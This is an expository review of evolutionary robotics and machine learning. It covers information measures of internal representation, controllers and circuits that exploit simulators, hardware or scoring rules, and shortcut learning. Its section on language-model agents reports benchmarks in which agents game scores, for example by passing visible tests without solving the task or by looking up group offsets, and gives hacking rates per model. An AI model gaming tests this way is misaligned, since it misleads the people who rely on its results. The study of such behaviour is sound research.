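Degenaar and Myin (2014) argue in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* that cases of thinking about absent things can't advance the debate, because whether such thinking requires representations depends on whether more basic forms of cognition do. That may be true of the philosophical dispute, but removing the feature from view is still useful for testing an agent, since it rules out the explanation that the agent simply responds to what it currently senses.

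### Measuring what the sensors leave out

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, turned this idea into a number. Let E be the state of the world, S the sensor readings and M the agent's internal states, in which they include the outputs to the motors. Their measure is

R = I(E; M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M).

H(E | S) is the uncertainty about the world, in bits, that remains for someone who knows the sensor readings. H(E | S, M) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the internal states. R is the first minus the second, which is the information the internal states carry about the world beyond what the sensors show at that moment.

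Suppose a cue appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and an agent must later turn to that side. The cue's side is one bit of information.

| Agent | Sensors | Internal state | H(E given S) | H(E given S and M) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive, cue in view | show the side | copies the sensors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stores the bit, cue gone | blank | differs by side | 1 | 0 | 1 |
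| Stands on the cue's side, cue gone | blank | same for both sides | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reactive agent's internal state correlates perfectly with the cue, so the ordinary mutual information between them is one bit. R is 0, however, because the sensors already carry that information. When the cue has gone and the sensors are blank, a stored bit is the only thing in the agent that reduces uncertainty about the cue, so R is 1.

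An agent that stores the cue's side in its body position solves the task with R at 0 throughout. During the delay, its network is in the same state whichever side the cue was on. When the agent reaches the junction, its sensors detect the nearer wall, so H(E | S) is 0 from then on. A perfect score on a memory task therefore doesn't imply a positive R. R also depends on what the experimenter counts as part of M. If M included body position, R would be 1 during the delay.

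R can be positive even when the internal state alone gives no information about the world. Suppose an agent has one on-off sensor and stores its previous reading, and let E be whether the reading has just changed. If all four combinations of previous and present reading are equally likely, neither reading alone gives any information about E, but the two together determine it, so R is 1. The block-catching task described below needs comparisons like this, because no single reading gives a block's direction. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, report that the information shared by world, sensors and internal states is mostly negative, which makes R larger than the plain mutual information between the world and the internal states. A gannet that compares two successive views would also have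 a positive R for the time to impact, although Cliff and Noble use it as an example of doing without representations.

R doesn't measure whether an agent uses the information it holds. Marstaller and colleagues meant to exclude cases like a camera, whose chip mirrors the scene, and R is 0 while the camera points at a cat. But if the camera then turns to a blank wall, R is positive, because the picture in its memory still carries information about the cat that the present reading lacks, even though the camera does nothing with the picture. R can also be above 0 in a network with no feedback if a hidden neuron receives each sensor reading one step late, because the neuron then carries slightly old information about the world. An experimenter who finds a positive R still has to disturb the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

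### How R changes as agents evolve

Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on a variant of Beer's task. An agent sits on the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join. A block falls one square per step and slides one square sideways, always in the same direction. The agent moves at most one square per step and has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. It has four upward sensors, two on each side of a blind spot two squares wide.

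A narrow block directly over the blind spot gives the same reading as no block. Only three of the eight possible readings identify the block's size. The block is wide if only the two inner sensors respond, and narrow if one inner sensor responds alone. The agent has to compare readings from at least two moments, and Marstaller and colleagues report that no agent can master the task without memory.

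They described the world with four bits: whether any sensor was on, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was wide, and which way it was sliding. This choice limits what R can detect, since a network might track something nobody listed. The sensors fully determine the first bit, so it adds nothing to R when the world and sensors are measured at the same moment. The 2018 study used only the other three.

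The study compared two kinds of network, each with four sensor nodes, ten internal nodes, two motor nodes and evolvable connections. One was an artificial neural network, whose units add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a smooth curve. The other was a Markov brain, in which logic gates connect nodes that are either on or off. Each kind went through 200 evolutionary runs, with populations of 100 over 10,000 generations. Fitness depended on the outcome of 80 trials, one for every combination of starting position, size and direction.

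| | Markov brains | Artificial neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a perfect score | 18 of 200 | none (best: 77 of 80 trials) |
| R over the generations | rose | rose, but less |
| Correlation of R with final fitness across runs | 0.55 | −0.10 (not significant) |

R and fitness both rose over the generations, but many other things about the networks changed too. Comparing finished runs is a better test. In that comparison, the fitter agents had more R than the less fit ones among the Markov brains, but not among the neural networks.

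Marstaller and colleagues suspect that the neural networks' smooth units make it hard for the networks to store facts about the world. The way they measured R may also partly explain why it was low. They turned each continuous activation into a 0 or a 1, depending on whether it was below zero. A unit that rested at 0.2 for narrow blocks and 0.8 for wide ones would have counted as on in both cases, so the measurement would have missed what it stored about block width. Such rounding can lower R but never raise it. They argue that it causes no bias, but their argument holds exactly only when the rounding steps are very fine, and they used only two levels, the fewest possible.

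Some evidence also suggests that the agents used their internal states. In the Markov brains, the preceding sensor reading predicted the motor outputs better at first, then less and less well. In both kinds of network, the part of the output that couldn't be predicted from the sensors grew. R was also higher when the internal states were compared with the world two steps earlier than with the present world, and it was lower again at three steps. This is consistent with a short memory for the readings that reveal a block's direction, though a two-step delay would give much the same result.

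A logic program reduced one Markov brain with a perfect score to eight formulas, which state exactly how each node depends on the others. Marstaller and colleagues still could not tell from the formulas how the agent did its task. By measuring R for each node and each feature, they at least learned which nodes carried information about a block's size or direction. So a full causal description can exist without anybody understanding the agent, and a description in terms of features may still be useful. This bears on Cliff and Noble's prediction that talk of representation will fade once an analysis is complete.

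### Robots with internal maps

Several researchers have reported evolved robots with an internal map, and the criteria give different verdicts on two of the best known.

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada evolved a Khepera robot in an arena of 40 by 45 cm. A tower of small lamps stood in one corner of the dark room, above a patch of black floor that instantly recharged the robot's simulated battery. A full battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. Fitness rewarded speed and distance from obstacles, and the robot earned nothing while on the patch. The score did not directly reward recharging, but a robot that recharged operated longer, up to 150 steps, and could collect more points.

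After 240 generations over ten days, the best robot roamed the arena and usually returned to the charger with about a tenth of its battery left. When placed at the same four spots, it avoided the charger if its battery was full and drove straight there if its battery was nearly empty. Floreano and Mondada recorded one of the network's five hidden units, which had feedback, with the robot at regularly spaced positions. The unit's activity varied across the arena like the heights on a contour map, with a different pattern for each of the two directions the robot faced. They compared the unit to the place cells of the rat hippocampus, which fire when the rat is in a particular spot, and concluded that the robot had an internal representation of its environment.

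This map meets the correlation criterion. But they recorded it with the feedback signals held at their average values, so the unit depended only on the present sensor readings, and R is 0 for the map as measured. Those readings provide a good deal of information about position, because the robot can sense the nearby walls and the light from a lamp in one corner. When the robot drove freely, the same unit was mostly quiet and became active when the battery ran low, and its activity did not visibly follow the map's pattern.

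The behavioural tests don't establish that the robot stores a map either. With the lamps switched off, the robot started circling in the middle of the arena when its battery ran low, probably looking for the light. In *Evolution of neural control structures*, Mondada and Floreano removed the black paint instead, and the robot went to the usual corner and searched there until its battery was empty. It may have remembered the place or followed the light. The two explanations would predict different behaviour if the tower were moved to another corner.

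This robot's behavior did depend on its internal state. It could not navigate properly when the experimenters cut the feedback connections. From some starting points, it missed the charger if it began at rest but reached it if it was already moving. Both results show that the robot's history affected its actions, but they don't show that it had a map.

The maze robot that Nolfi describes has a better claim to a stored location. As it goes round and round, the activations of its two slow internal neurons settle into a repeating loop in which different values go with different places. A simplified calculation with a single neuron shows how this can happen. Let the neuron's activation y follow

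dy/dt = (A − y)/20,

with time in seconds, where A is 1 in a lit corridor and 0 in a dark one. Each lap consists of 20 seconds in the lit corridor and then 20 seconds in each of two dark corridors that look identical.

| Point on the lap | Activation |
|---|---|
| End of the lit corridor | 0.67 |
| End of the first dark corridor | 0.24 |
| End of the second dark corridor | 0.09 |

In the dark, an activation above 0.24 means the first corridor and one below it means the second. The sensor readings don't distinguish the two corridors, so R is one bit for this question.

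Such a state can also be wrong. If someone carried the robot from the start of the first dark corridor to the start of the second, the activation would still be 0.67, the value for the place it had left. If the robot drove through the dark at half speed, the activation would fall too far and match a place further along. Driving on would correct both errors, because each normal lap shrinks any deviation to about 5% of its size. The actual robot also has a separate output that signals when it is back at the place where it found the black disc. An experimenter could carry it to another corridor and see where it signals. If it signalled in the wrong place, this would show both that the robot uses the state and that the state can be wrong.

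Nolfi (2008), in *On the Coupling between Agent Internal and Agent/Environmental Dynamics*, reports that these robots generalised remarkably well to new environments. This is evidence against the robots having memorised a sequence of movements. But a state that depends on timing should fail in some mazes, such as those where the same sequence of readings leads to two different places.

### How the task shapes the network

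If memory tasks encourage internal representations, harder memory tasks should produce more elaborate networks. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) tested this prediction with four block-catching tasks. The agents were Markov brains with only two sensors, one square apart, and at most four hidden elements. Each task had 50 evolutionary runs of 60,000 generations.

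| Catch (width) | Avoid (width) | What the agent must remember to judge size | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | nothing, as only the wide block can cover both sensors | 94% |
| 1 | 2 | an earlier reading | 94% |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | an earlier reading | 83% |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | readings from at least three steps | 80% |

In all four tasks the agent also needs memory to work out which way the block is moving.

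The measures came from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. A "concept" is a group of one or more elements whose present state constrains the network's past and future in a way that its separate parts do not. Φ measures how much the whole set of concepts would change if the network were cut in two. The number of concepts and Φ were both lowest in the task with widths 1 and 3 and highest in the one with widths 3 to 6. The most informative comparison is between the two tasks with a single block of each kind, because the agents scored equally well on them. The agents that had to remember an earlier reading to judge size still evolved more concepts, so better performance can't explain the difference.

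However, agents could solve the task in more than one way. Thirteen runs reached a perfect score on widths 1 and 3, and in seven of them Φ was 0. Those seven agents had memory, but each of their two hidden elements fed back only on itself. Six of the 22 agents with perfect scores on widths 1 and 2 also had a Φ of 0. On the hardest task, all eight runs that scored above 90% produced networks with feedback between elements.

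A task's demands also depend on the agent's body. Albantakis and colleagues found that agents with fewer or less reliable sensors or motors evolved more concepts and more integration. With one sensor disabled, an agent needs memory to judge size even in the task with blocks of widths 1 and 3, because no single reading can show that a block covers two sensors.

These numbers measure relations among the network's own elements, so they can't replace R. A network could have many concepts yet carry little information about the blocks. The numbers do support the narrower claim that a greater need for memory tends to produce more internal structure.

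The kind of network affects where information is stored, even when the task and the score are the same. Hintze and colleagues evolved Markov brains, simple recurrent networks and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) on a similar task with blocks two and four squares wide. The simple recurrent networks remember by copying ten of their outputs back to their inputs, while the LSTMs have additional machinery for keeping and updating stored values. They analysed only agents with perfect scores and calculated how much information each internal node carried about the block's size, location and direction beyond what the sensors provided.

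A node's mixing score is calculated by taking the smaller amount of information in each pair of features and adding these amounts up. A node with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about location scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A node that carries information about only one feature scores 0. The Markov brains were the least mixed and the simple recurrent networks the most, with nearly every node carrying a little information about every feature. Someone who searched such a network for a "size neuron" could find none and wrongly conclude that the network has no information about size, or find ten and learn little from any of them.

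The Markov brains were also the most robust when random values replaced some sensor readings, and the simple recurrent networks were the least robust. Hintze and colleagues take this as a sign that spreading information across nodes makes a network fragile. But their trend line runs through the averages of only three kinds of network, which also differ in their wiring and in whether their nodes are on-off or continuous. Comparing networks of the same kind that spread information to different degrees would be a fairer test.

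## Solutions that exploit the simulator, the apparatus or the score

The block-catching agents did catch the blocks, whether or not they represented them. But a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent performs the intended task. Selection acts on the score, and a controller can raise it by exploiting a fault in the simulator, a quirk of the equipment or a gap in the scoring rule.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary experiments that surprised the people who ran them. They picked these from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits", so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such surprises happen. Some of the surprises are good solutions. Watson and Ficici evolved real robots with two wheels and two light sensors, the same layout as Braitenberg's carts, to see whether his crossed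 wiring would evolve. Some instead reached the lamp by spinning in loops that drifted towards it. The spinning robots still worked at high motor speeds, where robots with the crossed wiring reacted too slowly. Spinning also worked despite differences between individual robots, and made them less likely to get stuck in corners.

Whether a solution counts as an exploit can depend on the purpose of the task. Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they searched in simulation for the fastest gait at every combination of foot use. They expected to find no gait in which the feet never touch the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. That gait is valid if the robot only has to get somewhere on broken feet, but useless if it carries a camera on its back.

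| Solution | Does the task during the test? | Still does it when incidental conditions change? |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen but valid | yes | yes |
| Depends on an accident of the test | yes | no |
| Reward hacking | no | (nothing to preserve) |

The score is the same in all three rows. To tell them apart, someone has to watch the behaviour and then change the conditions.

### A circuit that depended on its own chip

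In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved an electronic circuit rather than a robot controller, and scored every candidate on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. An 1,800-bit genotype set what each cell computed and where its output went.

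The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. An engineer would normally include a clock or a capacitor to time the waves, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the waves have periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to time them using components about 100,000 times too fast.

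In each evaluation, the circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and an integrator added up its output voltage over each burst. The fitness was

F = (1/10) |k₁A₁ − k₂A₁₀|,

where A₁ is the sum of the integrator's readings for the 1 kHz bursts and A₁₀ the sum for the 10 kHz bursts. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, and Thompson had a good reason for the difference. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two waves, so with equal constants a plain connection from input to output earned a small score, and evolution could not get past it. Thompson had found a way to score without doing the task, and closed it.

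The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program restored the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and tried another.

The circuit needed only the 32 cells that remained, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant badly degraded the circuit, although no other cell received its output. Thompson concluded that such cells must affect their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The program also missed several cells whose individual effects were too small to measure. Holding all of them constant together did noticeable damage, so Thompson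 had to check these cells by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. Disabling parts of a neural network one by one can also miss parts whose effects are noticeable only in combination.

Later probing revealed part of the mechanism. When the input goes high, the circuit settles into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds. When the input drops again, one part of the circuit begins to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high, and other parts turn differences in the oscillation into a steady output. Something must therefore store how long the input was high while no logic signal is changing. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, mention stray capacitance (small, unintended stores of charge) as a possibility. If stray capacitance is responsible, the circuit has an internal state that does not appear in its wiring diagram.

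Thompson's circuit did the task, but it relied on incidental physical properties of one region of the chip and on a limited range of temperatures. It worked over the 10-degree range that the chip had experienced during evolution. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for one of the tones. Moving the best design to another region of the same chip reduced its fitness by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

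Newer chips vary too. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of one model, where it ran at four different frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well.

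### An oscillator that was a radio

The experiment that Bird and Layzell describe had a simpler aim, to connect ten transistors into a circuit that oscillates at 25 kHz without a capacitor. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score for frequency alone gave selection nothing to work with. Layzell therefore also rewarded the amplitude of the output, even if it was only noise:

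- fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or less;
- fitness = a + k (f_min/f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz.

Here a is the average amplitude and f the average frequency over 20 samples, taken within about two milliseconds. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, and k is a constant. A strong, steady signal at 25 kHz scores best. Layzell set the 60 Hz limit so that no circuit could score for frequency by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

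Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms provided the input. The experimenters confirmed this by holding a hand near the circuit. The output voltage rose and stayed up while the hand was there, but fell if they earthed the person whose hand it was.

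Layzell had excluded one outside signal, the mains hum, but not the signals from the computers. The fitness function measured the circuit's output, but not whether the circuit had generated it. Scoring each circuit inside an earthed metal box would probably have identified the receivers, since a real oscillator doesn't need an outside signal.

Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the experimenters reloaded one of these circuits, it worked with the iron on or off, but only if the software set the switches in the original order. This suggests that the circuit needed a particular starting charge. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only with the oscilloscope connected, because it gave them a path to ground. An agent should therefore also pass its test without the measuring equipment.

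The receivers were examples of reward hacking under the rule given earlier, because they never generated an oscillation. The circuits that needed the soldering iron or the oscilloscope did what Layzell wanted, but only because that equipment happened to be present during the test.

### Faults in simulated physics

Most researchers evolve their agents in simulation, where trials are much faster and no hardware can break. No simulator matches the world exactly, and the difference is often called the reality gap. An error that is harmless in ordinary movements can still matter a great deal, because selection favours any unusual movement that gains a higher score from the error.

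Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, and some of the creatures had to swim. As Lehman and colleagues recount, his simulator first used Euler's method, which advances the simulation in small time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. Some creatures reached impossible speeds in the water by twitching small body parts very fast.

The energy comes from Euler's method, as a simulated weight on a frictionless spring shows. Each step multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, the energy grows by about 4% every second at one swing per second, and 2.7-fold at five. Slow creatures would hardly benefit, so a researcher who tested the simulator on ordinary movements could easily miss the fault.

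Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells in a simulator that used finer time steps for creatures with more cells, because it treated them as less stable. Selection produced creatures with only a few cells, which the simulator moved in coarse steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them back out with an upward force. The creatures gained energy from this error, which made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum size, added damping at the ground and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

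In both cases, rerunning the finished creature with a much shorter time step would be an easy check. A gait that relies on real physics should hardly change, while one that depends on the error should slow down or collapse.

In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Some of the evolved programs braked so hard that the number for the force was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress and gave a perfect score to programs that would have wrecked the aircraft. Feldt became suspicious because almost perfect solutions appeared at once on a problem he had expected to be hard.

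### Jakobi's minimal simulations

The obvious response to the reality gap is a more accurate simulator, which takes longer to build and runs more slowly. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) argued that accuracy matters only for the parts of the simulation that a controller relies on. With his three-step method, a researcher can choose those parts in advance and make all the others useless to the controller.

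1. **Choose the base set.** These are the interactions between robot and world that the behaviour should rest on, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. The simulation models them, at least roughly. Whatever else it needs in order to run, Jakobi calls an implementation aspect.
2. **Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial,** so widely that no controller can score reliably by using it.
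3. **Vary the base set slightly from trial to trial,** by about as much as the model might be wrong. Controllers then have to tolerate the errors that remain.

The fitness function at the start averaged scores over trials, so two controllers that behaved identically in every trial tied. The second step breaks such ties. Suppose one controller uses only the base set and succeeds in every trial, while another depends on an implementation aspect and succeeds for only half of that aspect's possible settings. If the aspect stays fixed at a setting where the second controller succeeds, both score 1. If it changes at random between trials, the second controller's expected score drops to 0.5.

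The variation has to be between trials. Noise that is present in every trial is a constant feature of the simulated world, and controllers can come to need it. In earlier experiments by Jakobi and colleagues, robots evolved with more sensor noise than the real robot had, and some of the controllers used the extra noise and failed badly on the real machine. (The gantry robot that searched with the help of noise from a software error is a similar case.)

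Jakobi first tested the method on the T-maze task, using a Khepera robot, with a light as the signal. The base set covered the robot's movement, its light sensors' response to bright light, and its infrared readings in a straight, endless corridor. The program had about 300 lines of code and did not contain a T-junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second one and turned it 90 degrees to face a wall.

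The real maze has an opening behind the robot at that point, where the simulation had more wall. Jakobi therefore made the readings from that stretch of wall unreliable by setting them high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 cm, along with its length, the length of the lit section and the robot's starting direction. For the third step, he gave the wheels random speed errors and changed the response of the infrared sensors.

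Each evaluation averaged ten trials. A controller that turned at random would get all ten turns right in about one of every 1,024 evaluations, and a run had around 300,000 evaluations, so lucky scores were bound to occur. Jakobi's algorithm scored both parents again every time they produced an offspring, so a lucky score was short-lived.

Evolution took about four hours, compared with 17 months for the same trials in real time. Jakobi then ran one evolved controller on a real Khepera 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, and the robot turned the correct way every time. The narrowest corridor was outside the range used in the simulation.

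Reactive robots can solve some T-mazes by using their position as memory. Jakobi's jump between corridors put the robot in the middle of the new corridor, which would erase a record kept in its sideways position. A record in its heading might have survived. The network itself probably stored the side, but Jakobi did not test this directly.

The second experiment used the gantry robot, which had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square. Controllers evolved on the real robot were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting. When the Sussex researchers then hung up lamps that flashed at different frequencies, these controllers failed completely.

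Jakobi's simulation set the brightness of pixels without modelling the lamps. It used only the fact that, under almost any lighting, a pixel on one of the white shapes has a brightness of 14 or 15 and a pixel on the dark wall has one between 0 and 13. Within those limits, the values changed randomly over time in some trials, changed with the robot's direction in others, and stayed constant in the rest. Pixels on the floor or ceiling could take any value, so a controller gained nothing by using them. Jakobi also shifted the camera's angle and moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm.

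With the lamps flashing, one evolved controller steered the real robot to the triangle in 98 of 100 trials when the triangle was on the right and 97 of 100 when it was on the left. In three of the five failures, the robot missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time. In another, Jakobi was polishing the rails and blocking the light.

These results are impressive, and *Evolutionary Robotics: a Survey of Applications and Problems*, by Meyer, Husbands and Harvey, describes a football-playing Khepera that also evolved in a minimal simulation. But Jakobi reports no comparison runs without the variation, so the experiments don't measure how much it contributed to the success. Reaching the triangle under flashing lights also doesn't prove that the robot recognises triangles. Random lighting removes lighting as a shortcut cue, but it doesn't remove cues that belong to the objects themselves,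 and the triangle still had only about half the square's white area.

Since about 2017, researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, have used a similar method called domain randomisation. They train a robot's controller in many versions of a simulator that differ at random in properties such as colours, lighting, friction and mass, and hope that the controller will handle the real world as if it were one more version. Jakobi's method also requires the designer to decide which interactions the behaviour should depend on and to vary those only slightly.

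### Where random variation fails

Jakobi thought the hardest part was identifying the implementation aspects, since many are accidental by-products of the program. Any that the designer misses stay constant, and a controller can depend on them. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks that had to learn within their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects in every generation so that networks could not inherit knowledge of which ones to eat. But food and poison always alternated, and the best networks ignored nearly all sensory input and did the opposite of what had last been rewarded. Once the researchers noticed, shuffling the order was enough to fix the problem.

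Too much variation can make the task impossible to learn. Jakobi first tried the flashing-lights task with the kind of network from the earlier gantry experiments, and repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller. He eventually evolved one using a different type of network that could grow during evolution, but it took almost 6,000 generations. Fitzpatrick selected agents on circles and diamonds of many sizes to remove width as a cue, but never evolved a reliable agent.

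Varying the trials can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing, either, because a program that gets full marks for doing nothing in one trial will usually get them in the others too.

### Reward hacking by language-model agents

GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolution, and its fitness function counts how many tests a program passes. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

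Language-model agents, which use tools such as a code editor in a loop, now do much programming. They too can pass tests without solving the task. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this on 30 programming projects, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests check the same features in combination. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Part of the gap is probably due to the difficulty of combining features rather than to shortcuts, but it still measures how much the visible score overstates the quality of the work.

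Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built tasks in which the shortcut is known and optional. Agents had to predict a number or a category from a table of data and improve their score on a public test. The researchers also scored the result on hidden data without the shortcut. In one task, the rows came from groups, such as the customers of a company, and each row's target was

y = βᵀx + b + noise,

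where βᵀx is a weighted sum of the row's features and b is an offset for its group that has nothing to do with the features. The same groups appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a group's offset instead of predicting from the features. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 3 and the noise one of 1. An honest prediction then has a typical error of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and the look-up brings this close to 1. On new groups there is nothing to look up, and the advantage disappears.

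Two language models judged whether each run involved reward hacking. They found that it did in 57.1% of their judgments across seven agents and three tasks. The researchers added a rule warning against such shortcuts to half of the trials.

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
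| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Look-ups are easier to excuse in the runs without the rule, because the agents had instructions to raise the public score and nobody had told them that a look-up was wrong. Only GPT-5.4 did much better with the rule. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the rest, the rate was 46.8%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made almost no difference (56.3%, against 55.6% without the request). Newer models had replaced several of these agents by late 2026, so the figures don't describe the current ones.

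Larger datasets helped more than the rule did. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, probably because the genuine pattern is easier to find in more data. It did not fall in the task with the groups, where looking up the offset remained the easiest way to get a good score.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports much lower rates on multi-step tasks with tools, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero is a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained further with reinforcement learning, and V3's rate was 0.6%. This suggests that the extra training raised the rate, though it is only one pair of models. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks hacked more often on harder versions. As with the small datasets, reward hacking was more common where the honest solution was harder to reach.

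The two benchmarks do not show whether reward hacking rose or fell between particular models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such figures, because exploiting visible tests, tampering with the test environment and neglecting whatever the score leaves out are different things.

Language-model agents are easier to check than evolved controllers in one respect, because they write down much of their reasoning. In 72% of the reward-hacking episodes that Thaman recorded, the agent's written reasoning included an explicit justification. For six of the seven agents that Prasad and colleagues tested, at least 88% of the clear cases contained signs that the agent had noticed the problem. Reading the transcripts would therefore catch many cases, but catching an agent that gives no sign requires checking its results on data or tests it has never seen. Those data and tests must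 not guide the developers' choices either, because if a team keeps picking whichever agent does best on the hidden test, that test becomes part of the fitness function.

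## Shortcut cues in deep networks

A hidden test exposes a look-up only if the look-up fails on that test. Most tests of image classifiers come from the same collection of photographs as the training data, so a cue that works in training usually works in the test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition of shortcuts on this weakness. The paper covers deep networks, which have many layers of simple units and learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them.

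Many decision rules can fit the training data. Some of these also work on new examples from the same source, but only some of those keep working under distribution shift, a difference between the training conditions and the conditions of use. Shortcuts are the rules that work on new examples from the same source but fail after the shift.

In their demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. The circle-and-diamond agents fit the same scheme.

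| Tests the rule passes | Stars and moons | Circles and diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| None | say "star" for any white pixel | catch everything |
| Training only | memorise each training picture | succeed only from the starting positions used in selection |
| Training and same-source test | go by location | catch objects 20 to 30 units wide |
| All, including the shifted test | go by shape | go by shape |

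Fitzpatrick's agent coped with many starting positions, which amounts to passing the same-source test, but it avoided a circle as wide as a diamond.

The definition leaves open which shifts count, and even an agent that recognised shapes perfectly would fail if the object moved fast enough. Geirhos and colleagues ask for shifted tests that have a well-defined intended solution.

### Why training finds the easier cue

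Deep networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. Like a fitness function, the loss depends only on the output, so two cues that predict the label equally well can give the same loss. Even then, the trained network tends to rely on the simpler cue, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

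Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, demonstrated this bias with images made of two halves. One class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. To see which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half among the test images, which broke its link to the label. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the digits but barely changed when they shuffled the photographs.

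They also built artificial data in which they could measure a cue's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate the classes. One cue needed a single cut and the others needed four. Networks relied on the one-cut cue even when it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the others allowed 100%. So simplicity bias can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data.

The usual loss function is part of the reason. For a label y of 1 or −1 and a network output s, it is log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ), and the size of the correction that an example causes is proportional to

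1/(1 + eʸˢ).

At the start, s is near 0 and this factor is 0.5. Once the easy cue has raised ys to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The network needs the same corrections to learn the harder cue, so its progress on that cue stops before it has learned it. Geirhos and colleagues point to a similar effect in animals. An animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts food just as well.

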